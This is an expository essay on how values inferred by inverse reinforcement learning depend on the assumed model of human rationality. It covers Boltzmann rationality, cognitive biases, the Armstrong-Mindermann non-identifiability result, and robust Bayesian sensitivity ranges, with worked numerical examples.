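# How sensitive inferred human values are to the assumed model of human rationality

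## How are a person's values inferred from what they do?

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates what a person wants from a record of what the person does. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer writes a score for each outcome and a machine learns to act so that the score is high. For many tasks, nobody can write the score. A good driver can demonstrate good driving, but could hardly state how many seconds of delay an extra metre of distance from the next car is worth. Engineers therefore let machines learn the score from demonstrations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) lists applications in robotics, Google Maps route-finding and self-driving vehicles in heavy traffic.

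To infer a person's values from a record of their actions, the designer of the system has to assume something about how values produce behaviour. Designers usually assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with random errors. Real people are also impatient, overconfident and afraid of losses, so this assumption is at best roughly true, and the inferred values may shift if it is wrong.

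How much harm that does depends partly on what the inference is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a false account of the demonstrator's wishes is harmless if a machine only has to copy a skill and copies it well. If the aim is to learn what the person wants, the account itself has to be right.

### Rewards, policies and decision processes

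A reward function describes what a person values by giving a numerical score to each outcome or action. A policy specifies how likely the person is to take each action in each situation. Researchers usually study the two inside a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the person, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

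Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) use golf as one example in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the ball's position. An action is a choice of club and type of shot. The probabilities describe where the ball may land, which is less certain for difficult shots. Each stroke carries a one-point penalty.

A golfer who thinks about hitting over a pond has to weigh the stroke itself and everything that may follow from it. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), puts this into one number: the total discounted reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman equation breaks that number into parts:

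Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and V(s′) is the Q-value of the best action in s′. Reinforcement learning computes the Q-values and a policy from a known reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the unknown reward from known actions.

### Bayes' rule for rewards

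Behaviour seldom singles out one reward function. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drew a decision process with four states in which a high reward at any one of three of them would reasonably explain the same policy. More data need not help: as Bajgar and colleagues note, several reward functions can fit a person's behaviour equally well however many demonstrations there are. Ramachandran and Amir's answer was to stop looking for a single best reward function and to give every candidate a probability. Bayes' rule supplies it:

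P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". P(R) is the prior, the probability of reward function R before anyone observes the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the reward, a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably carry no reward, and a prior with peaks at both ends for tasks with a few valuable goals. P(behaviour | R) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if R were what the person valued. The left-hand side is the reward posterior.

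The likelihood in Bayes' rule is the rationality model. Nothing else in the rule connects actions with values, so every assumption about human competence, patience or foresight has to be part of the likelihood. In Skalse and Abate's more abstract description, a behavioural model is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and inference works backwards from the policy to the reward function.

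Ramachandran and Amir also assumed that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward, not experimenting to learn about the surroundings, and that the demonstrator's policy stays the same throughout. Under these assumptions, the probabilities of the separate actions can be multiplied together. They also proved that a machine can minimize its expected loss of value, compared with the best policy for the unknown reward, by acting on an average of the candidate reward functions. It weights each function by its posterior probability and follows the best policy for that average. An error in the likelihood can therefore change the machine's behavior, because it shifts the posterior and with it the average reward, which may change the best policy.

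People seem to reason about each other in a similar way. Baker and colleagues showed participants animated figures moving through mazes and asked what goals the figures had. In three experiments, they compared the answers with inferences made by applying Bayes' rule to a noisy planner, and found quantitative support for the idea that people make approximately rational inferences of this kind. The mazes were very simple, though, and the model could match people's judgements even if those judgements were wrong.

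### The Boltzmann-rational model

The likelihood that Ramachandran and Amir chose has become the standard one. In the Boltzmann-rational model the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions b available to the person and makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the probability that the person takes the best action approaches one. Ramachandran and Amir, who called the parameter α, described it as the observer's degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability. The model is named for its resemblance to the Boltzmann distribution in physics, where temperature corresponds to 1/β.

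Choice probabilities depend only on the differences in value between actions. If one action is worth one unit more than another, the odds in its favour are exp(β), or about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1. With a difference of two units, they are about 7.4 to 1. Doubling all the rewards while halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so a unit of reward has no meaning until β is fixed.

For a single choice with no consequences to plan for, the Q-values reduce to rewards and P(a) is proportional to exp(βR(a)). With two options this becomes

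P(A chosen over B) = logistic(β(R(A) − R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

Developers use this form in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that practitioners typically treat β as a single constant, as if all annotators were equally reliable on all questions.

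In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer. The exponential formula has this property. Economists call this formula the multinomial logit model. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces his version to Luce's work and to a practical problem about how planners select highway routes, and calls the independence property "sometimes undesirable". The formula predicts that a second bus on the same road would draw passengers from cars and from the first bus in equal proportion, which is hard to believe.

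Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) also tested the other early version on driving. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the exponential rule to whole routes instead of single actions. Suppose three routes to a destination are equally good, and two of them share their first turn. The whole-route model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the lone route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. The group recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, and fitted both models to a fifth of the remainder. On the other four fifths, the most likely route under the whole-route model matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the action-by-action model. This is a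 small gain in predicting routes, and it cannot show whether the weights the model learned for turns and side streets match the drivers' own.

So "noisily rational" refers to a family of models, and no single version is standard. Bajgar and colleagues still calculate Q-values as if every choice after the current one will be perfect. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses the same exponential formula with "soft" Q-values, which typically replace the value of the best later action with a smoothed average over later actions, log Σ exp(Q).

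*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential form by assuming that a person settles for "good enough", meaning that the expected reward of their choice falls short of the best by a fixed amount ε. Of all the ways of choosing that fit this description, the Boltzmann formula is the most random, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger ε means a smaller β. The paper also applies the formula to behavior that is less obviously a choice. For example, a person who switches a robot off has chosen "off" over letting it carry on, and the robot can treat that as a comparison between two courses of events.

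The derivation is a reason to use the formula when an observer knows only how far someone falls short on average, but observers often know more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that Boltzmann rationality models a failure to optimise, not learning or exploring. For any β above zero, the formula also makes the action with the highest Q-value the most probable one, so it cannot represent someone who consistently favours a worse action.

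### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Psychologists have documented many mistakes that consistently push people's choices in one direction. Bounded rationality here means this kind of systematic departure from optimal choice. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) modeled it by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Replacing the choice of the best action with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality. Altering the discount factor, the transition probabilities or the reward gives biases that noise cannot reproduce.

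Short-sightedness is the simplest. The person plans with a discount factor g that is smaller than the true γ:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + g Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with g < γ

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives a reward of 3 two steps later. With the normal discount factor, γ = 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so waiting is better. For a person with g = 0.5 it is worth only 0.75, so that person takes the 1. An observer who assumes the normal discount factor will tend to conclude that the person doesn't value the larger reward much. Chan and colleagues also consider people who plan a fixed number of steps ahead and ignore everything after that.

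Illusion of control is a false belief about the world, the belief that chance will obey. The person's values are intact, but the planning uses distorted probabilities:

Pₙ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σ P(s″ | s, a)ⁿ

The sum again runs over all possible next states. With n = 1, the person's beliefs are correct. As n grows, the person assigns more probability to the most likely outcome, until they plan as though it were certain.

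Invented numbers can illustrate the earlier example of the golfer at the pond. A shot over the water succeeds with probability 0.7 and then leaves two more strokes; if it fails, six remain. That is 3.2 further strokes on average, while going round leaves three, so the golfer should go round. With n = 2, the golfer believes the chance of success is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. The shot now seems to leave an average of 2.6 strokes, so the golfer hits over the water. An observer who assumes the golfer's beliefs are correct has to explain the choice some other way, perhaps by a taste for risk that the golfer does not have.

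A third group of changes affects the reward as the person perceives it. To imitate loss aversion, Chan and colleagues shrink large gains and losses logarithmically and then multiply the losses by a factor c. They treat optimism as a further distortion of the probabilities that shifts them towards the outcomes the person would like.

Bias and noise can also occur together. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, compute Q-values with a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities and then put them into the exponential formula. This changes only the likelihood in Bayes' rule. An observer who knew the bias could use the matching likelihood, but behaviour alone may not be enough to identify it.

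### Seven choices out of ten

A made-up example shows how the rationality parameter affects an inference. A person chooses between options A and B ten times, taking A seven times and B three times. The only two candidate reward functions are hypothesis A, under which the person values A one unit more than B, and hypothesis B, under which the reverse is true. The two hypotheses are equally probable before the first choice.

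Under the Boltzmann-rational model, hypothesis A makes each choice of A exp(β) times as probable as hypothesis B does, and each choice of B exp(−β) times as probable. Seven choices of A and three of B therefore give a likelihood ratio of exp(7β − 3β) = exp(4β). Since the prior odds were even, the posterior odds in favour of hypothesis A are also exp(4β).

| β | Chance of taking the preferred option | Posterior odds for hypothesis A | Posterior probability of hypothesis A |
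|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 73% | 55 to 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 88% | 2,981 to 1 | 0.9997 |

The ten choices are the same in every row, but each is stronger evidence of what the person prefers when people are assumed to slip less often. If slips are common, each choice is weak evidence for the option chosen. If they are rare, each choice is strong evidence, and the surplus of four choices for A becomes overwhelming. Only the surplus enters the formula, so 52 choices of A in a hundred would give the same odds. This odd result arises because the example allows only two hypotheses. It leaves out the possibility that the person hardly cares either way, which nearly even choices would suggest.

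A machine choosing for this person would make the same choice in every row. The average of the two reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, puts A ahead of B by 0.76 units at β = 0.5, by 0.96 at β = 1 and by 0.999 at β = 2, so by Ramachandran and Amir's result the machine should take A each time. Changing β affects how confident the machine is that the person prefers A, but any β above zero still favours A, because the model always makes the preferred option the more likely choice. Assuming that the person is short-sighted can reverse the inferred preference. If A pleases at once and B only later, a person could take A seven times in ten and still value B more.

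## Can behaviour show which model of rationality is right?

More choices of the same kind would not show whether the person in the example values A more, or values B more but is too impatient to wait for it. Suppose the person takes A in 700 of a thousand rounds. The observer can now predict the next choice well, but with suitable numbers for the rewards and the impatience, both explanations predict a 70% chance of A. Each new choice then supports them equally, so the odds between them under Bayes' rule stay the same as in the prior.

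### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They describe a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs, so it serves as the rationality model. To rule out a shortage of data, they assume the observer knows the person's policy π and the environment completely. The observer then has to split π into a planner and a reward function with p(R) = π.

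Any reward function will do, because for every R there is a planner that ignores R and always returns π. The proof takes one line, but it leaves Bayes' rule without a likelihood. The probability of the policy is now a sum over planners,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

and it has no value until somebody chooses P(p), the prior over planners. If there are finitely many reward functions and policies, and every planner is equally probable, then P(π | R) is the same for every R. The observer ends up with exactly the probabilities they started with.

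Some of the planner-reward pairs that fit the behaviour are absurd. The person may want nothing and act out of habit, in which case the reward is zero everywhere and the planner always returns π. Or the person may be perfectly rational and have wanted every blunder, in which case the reward is 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else. The worst pair describes a person who works against their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R, so if p applied to R returns π, −p applied to −R does too. Behaviour that fits a person who pursues R therefore also fits a person who values the exact opposite and always pursues what they dislike.

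The Boltzmann-rational model allows this reversal. A person with β = 1 who values A one unit more than B chooses A 73% of the time, and so does a person with β = −1 who values B one unit more than A. Requiring β to be positive excludes the second person, but no record of either person's choices could justify that requirement.

Watching the person in new surroundings does not help, since the reversed pair predicts the same behaviour there too. A machine also cannot rule out large losses by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

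### Why simple explanations do not settle it

A planner that ignores what the person wants looks contrived, and scientists normally prefer simpler theories. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference rules out such planners. They measured simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

Adding one instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns the shortest program for any pair that fits π into a program for π. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The absurd pairs are close to this minimum, because a few extra lines turn a program for π into the planner that always returns π, or into the reward that gives 1 for whatever π does. The reversed pair only adds two minus signs to the true pair, so it is about as simple.

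This reasoning works only in a programming language in which such operations are short. It would fail in a language where the single character 0 stood for the true pair. Programs that are "about as simple" as each other could also differ by ten bits, which a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit turns into odds of about a thousand to one. Whether those bits would count against the right pair depends on the programming language, not on anything the person did.

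Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account of a person has to include the size of each bias in each situation. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Opinions about what is rational also vary between cultures, and individuals change theirs. These are reasonable grounds for the conjecture, but they are far from proving it. Even if it is false, the reversed pair still has to be ruled out.

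Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising only complicated rewards favours the explanation that the person wants nothing. If only complicated planners are penalised, the favoured explanation is that the person wanted every mistake they made.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

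One of their examples is a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that his hand is stronger. The two rewards are exact opposites here, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could tell whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only if they already knew what each part of the procedure represented.

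### The exchange between β and the size of rewards

A milder ambiguity remains even if everyone accepts the Boltzmann-rational model with a positive β. Doubling the rewards has the same effect on choices as doubling β, so we cannot use choices to tell which was doubled. The same is true with "soft" Q-values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives equations for them in which behaviour depends only on the reward divided by the amount of noise.

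In the example of seven choices out of ten, β affected the posterior because the two hypotheses fixed the difference in value at one unit. If the difference can take any size, the fit is best when β times the difference equals ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Differences of 1.7 units at β = 0.5, 0.85 at β = 1 and 0.42 at β = 2 therefore fit equally well.

For one person and one β this is harmless, because rescaling doesn't change the order of preferences. It matters when a machine has to weigh one person's rewards against another's. Suppose Ann chooses A over B 73% of the time, Ben chooses B over A 88% of the time, and a machine must pick one option for both by adding up their rewards. If β = 1 for both, Ann prefers A by one unit of reward and Ben prefers B by two, so the machine picks B. If Ann is careless (β = 0.5) and Ben is careful (β = 4), she prefers A by two units and he prefers B by half a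 unit, so the machine picks A. The same thing can happen within one person who takes more care over some decisions than others.

### Learning the bias along with the values

Several groups have tried to infer the rationality model and the reward together. They avoid the impossibility result by allowing only some rationality models, or by adding information that choices do not contain.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for noise, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Evans and colleagues also distinguished naive people, who do not foresee that they will change their minds, from sophisticated people, who foresee the change and plan around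 it. Their algorithm assigns a probability to every combination of tastes, beliefs, discounting, noise and foresight.

In one invented scene, a person walking to a vegetarian café goes into a doughnut shop on the way. The algorithm concludes that the person is either very erratic or naive. If naive, they must prefer the café, because they set out for it, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnut shop. In other scenes, the person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking a detour to the café to avoid temptation. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, whereas a version without inconsistent discounting favoured the doughnut shop.

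Of 50 people who saw the same three scenes, 54% chose the café. This near-even split is weak support for the algorithm, though it suggests that many people do more than count visits. There was also no right answer to check against, since the person was fictional. The figure of 0.59 also depends on the prior, and rises when the researchers make very noisy behaviour less probable in advance. The method yields a conclusion because it includes only planners that try to get good meals and fail in a few familiar ways, and none that seek out bad meals.

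Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, wanted to infer rewards without listing biases in advance. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who blames the wrong bias, such as a weakness for immediate pleasures, may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour.

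They assumed throughout that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. That assumption alone still permits the reversed pair, so they tried two further assumptions. One was that the demonstrator is close to optimal, which they built in by first training the network on simulated optimal behaviour. The other was that the researcher knows the reward in some tasks.

The test used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator: an optimal one, five biased ones, and a noisy version of each. They moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Each method received 8,000 policies. In the version with known rewards, 7,000 came with their rewards, and the method had to infer the rewards behind the other 1,000. The score was the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred values.

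| Source of the planner | Reward earned, average over 12 demonstrators | Correct predictions of the optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned together with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned together with the rewards, no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

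The last row shows that Armstrong and Mindermann's problem occurs in a real algorithm. Without the assumption that the demonstrator is nearly optimal, the network predicted behaviour best but recovered almost nothing of the demonstrator's values. Accurate predictions of a person's behaviour are therefore no evidence that an algorithm has correctly inferred their values.

Learning the planner improved on the Boltzmann assumption by seven to ten percentage points. Shah and colleagues considered this gain small compared with the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner led to 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact planner also did better than the learned ones with all five noise-free biased demonstrators, although it made no allowance for their biases. However, it led to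 only 8.7% of the possible reward when an otherwise optimal demonstrator was noisy.

Later work suggests that much of the loss came from the method. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skipped the planner and trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples with known rewards. On the same grids, their method matched or beat the known-reward method of Shah and colleagues with every demonstrator, and came close to the maximum. It also worked on behaviour that no ordinary rationality model would produce. In a simulated task of picking up and moving an object with a robot arm, the demonstrations only gestured towards the target. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

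This success required a lot of labelled data. The main experiments used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. The demonstrator must also behave the same way in later tasks as in the training tasks. A simulator can guarantee both conditions, but nobody has comparable labels for what people want from their jobs or friendships.

### Values or false beliefs?

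The golfer who hits over the pond may enjoy risk or may overrate the chance of success. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward and the demonstrator's beliefs about the world at the same time. Their method looks for the combination that maximises the average, over the recorded steps, of

log π(a | s) + λ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

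The first term is high when the estimated reward and beliefs make the demonstrator's actions probable. P̂ stands for the demonstrator's beliefs about what follows an action, and the second term is high when these beliefs agree with what actually followed. λ represents how accurate the researcher thinks the demonstrator's beliefs are. Without λ, the algorithm can attribute an action either to a high reward or to an overoptimistic belief about where the action leads, with no basis for choosing between them.

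Wei and colleagues tried three values of λ on a grid of 25 squares, where the demonstrator walked from one corner to the opposite one. At λ = 0.001, the estimated beliefs included many impossible diagonal steps, most of them pointing towards the goal. The algorithm placed only 21% of its estimate of the target on the true corner, compared with 43% at λ = 0.5 and 41% at λ = 10.

The demonstrator on this grid had accurate beliefs about it, so a strong prior in favour of accurate beliefs was bound to help. For the overconfident golfer, the same prior would lead the algorithm to infer wrongly that the golfer likes risk. A weak prior would allow the correct explanation, but also many wrong ones. The researcher therefore has to choose λ using other knowledge of the demonstrator. Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work.

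Newer studies extend the approach to other departures from perfect planning. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) addresses limited attention. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies a demonstrator who is still learning to act well, and proves that some methods can recover the reward in certain settings and that no such guarantee is possible in others. Rawat and Rust survey both the economics and the machine-learning literature and still find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with bounded rationality, or on distinguishing an inability to optimise from a false belief.

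### What other evidence would help?

An observer could ask the golfer how likely they are to clear the pond. If the golfer says 84% but their record shows 70%, the answer reveals a false belief, and there is less need to suppose a taste for risk. This assumes that the golfer answers honestly and acts on the number they give. A researcher can check answers about beliefs against the facts, but answers about values are less dependable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed people's assessments of their own values.

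Watching the same person in several environments can also help distinguish between particular explanations. Under the illusion of control described earlier, a golfer overestimates a 70% chance but judges a 50% chance correctly. At another pond, a shot over the water might be equally likely to leave two strokes or six, while going round leaves 3.9 on average. The shot leaves an average of four, so the overconfident golfer goes round, but a golfer who likes risk may still hit over the water. The comparison works because the observer has already narrowed the possible explanations to two and assumes that tastes and biases are the same at both ponds.

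New environments also deal with an ambiguity that remains when the rationality model is right. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out, choices cannot distinguish a reward r from

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

where h is any function that gives a number to each state. The extra terms act as a bonus for entering a state and an equal charge for leaving it, so they cancel out in any plan. If the transition probabilities change, they may no longer cancel. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car could learn a reward in the city that serves well there and fails in the countryside. They cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transitions are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The proof takes the choice rule as given, so it does nothing to exclude the reversed pair.

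When behaviour fits more than one set of rewards, economists often choose between them by fixing the reward of one action in advance. In a study of people reading serial fiction, for example, the researchers set the reward for giving up the story at zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit every choice perfectly and still give the wrong rewards.

Tasks with known rewards are the most useful addition, because they let a researcher observe the planner directly. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which researchers treated winning the game as worth 1 to the server and losing as worth 0, then inferred servers' beliefs about their chances from the direction of their serves. Even then, the researchers had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

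Known rewards can fix β as well. If a person picks the better of two options 73% of the time when the difference is known to be one unit, then β = 1. If they later choose A over B 88% of the time and β is still 1, A is worth two units more to them. But if they take more care over the later choice, so that β is 2, the difference is only one unit. The first estimate therefore depends on assuming that β stays the same across choices. Shah and colleagues call their own version of this assumption very strong, since people may use different rules of thumb in different kinds of task. A researcher can test it by fitting the planner on some tasks with known rewards and predicting behaviour in others. However, researchers can't run this test on the tasks that matter most, because the rewards in those tasks are what they are trying to infer.

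## How far can the conclusion move if the assumptions are partly wrong?

An observer who cannot test the rationality model on the choices that matter most can still work out how much the inferred values depend on it. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs, namely the prior, the likelihood and, if there is a decision to make, the losses. The statistician writes down a class of priors or likelihoods instead of a single one, applies Bayes' rule to every member and reports the lowest and highest answers.

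Ruggeri's *Bayesian Robustness* repeats an example from Berger in which an expert thinks an unknown number is as likely to be above 0 as below it, and has an even chance of lying between −1 and 1. A normal distribution fits this description, and so does a Cauchy distribution, which makes extreme values much more likely. If a noisy measurement comes out at 1, the normal prior gives an estimate of 0.69 and the Cauchy prior gives 0.52. If the measurement is 4.5, the estimates are 3.09 and 4.09. Nothing the expert said favours either prior, and how much the choice matters depends on the measurement.

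Comparing a few priors like this is informal sensitivity analysis. Odnoblyudova, Dellaporta and Briol (2026), in *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference*, warn that it can easily overlook other plausible assumptions that would change the conclusion. A global analysis covers every member of a class, and the global sensitivity is the distance between the highest and lowest answers. (Local analysis looks at derivatives, the effect of very small changes.)

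### The ε-contamination class

One well-studied class consists of all distributions of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, describe π₀ as the prior someone has chosen, q as a "contamination", and ε as the amount of error in π₀ that person considers possible. The statistician Peter Huber had proposed such mixtures to model outliers in data. According to Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, Huber was also the first to use them for priors, in 1973.

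When ε is 0.1, Ruggeri's formulas give an event with a base probability of 1% a range from 0.9% to 10.9%, because the whole contamination may fall on that event. A probability can therefore differ from its base value by much more than a tenth of that value, and the class includes priors that give far more probability to events the base prior treats as nearly impossible.

To find the range for rewards, let C be a set of reward functions, such as all those under which the person prefers A. Let L(R) be the likelihood of the observed behaviour under R, m the average likelihood under the base prior, and P₀(C) the posterior probability of C under the base prior. Bayes' rule then gives

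P(C) = [(1 − ε) m P₀(C) + ε Σ_C L(R)q(R)] / [(1 − ε) m + ε Σ L(R)q(R)]

The sum in the numerator runs over the rewards in C, and the sum in the denominator over all rewards. Suppose we want to make P(C) as high as possible. Putting contamination outside C only increases the denominator, so all of it should go inside. There it adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator, which raises a fraction below one, and a larger amount raises it further. The amount is ε times an average of likelihoods. An average is never larger than the largest number in it, so the best choice is to put all the contamination on the single reward in C with the highest likelihood. For the lowest P(C), it should all go on the most likely reward outside C. This gives

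upper probability = [(1 − ε) m P₀(C) + ε L_in] / [(1 − ε) m + ε L_in]

lower probability = (1 − ε) m P₀(C) / [(1 − ε) m + ε L_out]

where L_in and L_out are the highest likelihoods inside and outside C. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, credit Huber with the closed-form solution.

Other conclusions, such as the average reward of an action, also always reach their extremes when the contamination is on one point. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes the class as all the mixtures of one-point contaminations. Mixing two priors produces a mixture of their two posteriors, and an average under that mixture lies between the averages under the two posteriors, so mixing can't produce a more extreme average.

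### Contaminating the prior over rewards

No published study appears to have computed ε-contamination ranges for a reward posterior, so the figures below, for the person who took A seven times out of ten, are only an illustration. With β = 1 and even prior odds, the odds that the person values A one unit more than B (hypothesis A) were 54.6 to 1, a probability of 0.982.

If ε is 0.1, the prior probability of hypothesis A can lie anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower end, the posterior odds are 54.6 × 0.45/0.55, or 44.7 to 1. At the upper end, they are 66.7 to 1. The posterior probability therefore ranges from 0.978 to 0.985, so doubt about a tenth of the prior barely changes the conclusion.

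This reassuring result depends on there being only two candidate reward functions. Suppose the contamination may also fall on a third, under which the person values A and B equally. The observed sequence of ten choices has a probability of 0.00098 under indifference, compared with 0.00217 under hypothesis A and 0.00004 under hypothesis B. Because indifference explains the choices far better than a preference for B does, contamination reduces the probability of hypothesis A most when it falls on indifference. The lower probability of hypothesis A then falls to 0.894.

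### Contaminating the joint prior

A prior over rewards alone assumes the rationality model is correct, so an observer who is unsure about the model needs a joint prior over pairs of a reward function and a planner. Suppose the base prior puts all its weight on pairs whose planner has β = 1, and a tenth of that weight may be moved to any other pair.

One such pair describes a person who values B more but is impatient and therefore takes A 70% of the time. This fits the data very slightly better than hypothesis A, which predicts 73%. If all the contamination goes to this pair, the probability that the person values A more falls to 0.803. Allowing any planner at all can lower it much further. One possible pair combines valuing B more with a planner that produces exactly the observed sequence of ten choices, which gives the pair a likelihood of 1. The probability then ranges from 0.01 to 0.9998,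 so the observer has learned practically nothing from the data.

More data can even decrease the lower probability. If the person takes A in 700 of a thousand rounds, including the impatient person who always has a 70% chance of taking A reduces it from 0.803 to 0.29, because that hypothesis fits slightly better and the advantage accumulates over a thousand rounds.

Economists face this problem when data cannot fully determine a model's parameters. Giacomini and colleagues divide the prior for such a model into a part that data can revise and a part that data cannot. In one method, they keep a single prior for the revisable part and allow every possible prior for the rest. The lower probability of a set of parameter values is then the posterior probability that the set contains every value compatible with the data.

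Observing a person's behaviour can update the prior over their policy, but not the prior over their rewards given that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that every reward function is compatible with every policy if the planner, which maps rewards to policies, is unrestricted. So any set that contains some but not all of the possible rewards has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

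### Contaminating the choice probabilities

The observer can also keep the prior fixed and contaminate the likelihood:

P(a | R) = (1 − ε) × Boltzmann probability of a + ε × q(a)

*Credal Learning Theory* (2024) builds a class around a likelihood in this way, for statisticians who believe their model is only approximately true. With ε = 0.1, a person who values A one unit more takes A between 65.8% and 75.8% of the time, instead of 73.1%. Under hypothesis B, the same person takes A between 24.2% and 34.2% of the time.

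If q must be the same at every choice, though it may depend on the person's values, the posterior probability of hypothesis A ranges from 0.929 to 0.991. The lower figure applies to someone who takes A out of habit one time in ten, whatever they value. This habit makes choices of A weaker evidence, so the odds for hypothesis A fall from 54.6:1 to 13:1.

If q may change from one choice to the next, the probability of hypothesis A ranges from 0.760 to 0.998. In the worst case for A, a person who values B always slips towards the observed option, and a person who values A always slips away from it. Each choice of A then multiplies the odds by only 0.658/0.342, or 1.92, and each choice of B multiplies them by 0.242/0.758, or 0.32. Seven choices of A and three of B leave odds of 3.2 to 1 in favour of A. Contaminating the prior by a tenth as well lowers the probability only from 0.76 to 0.72.

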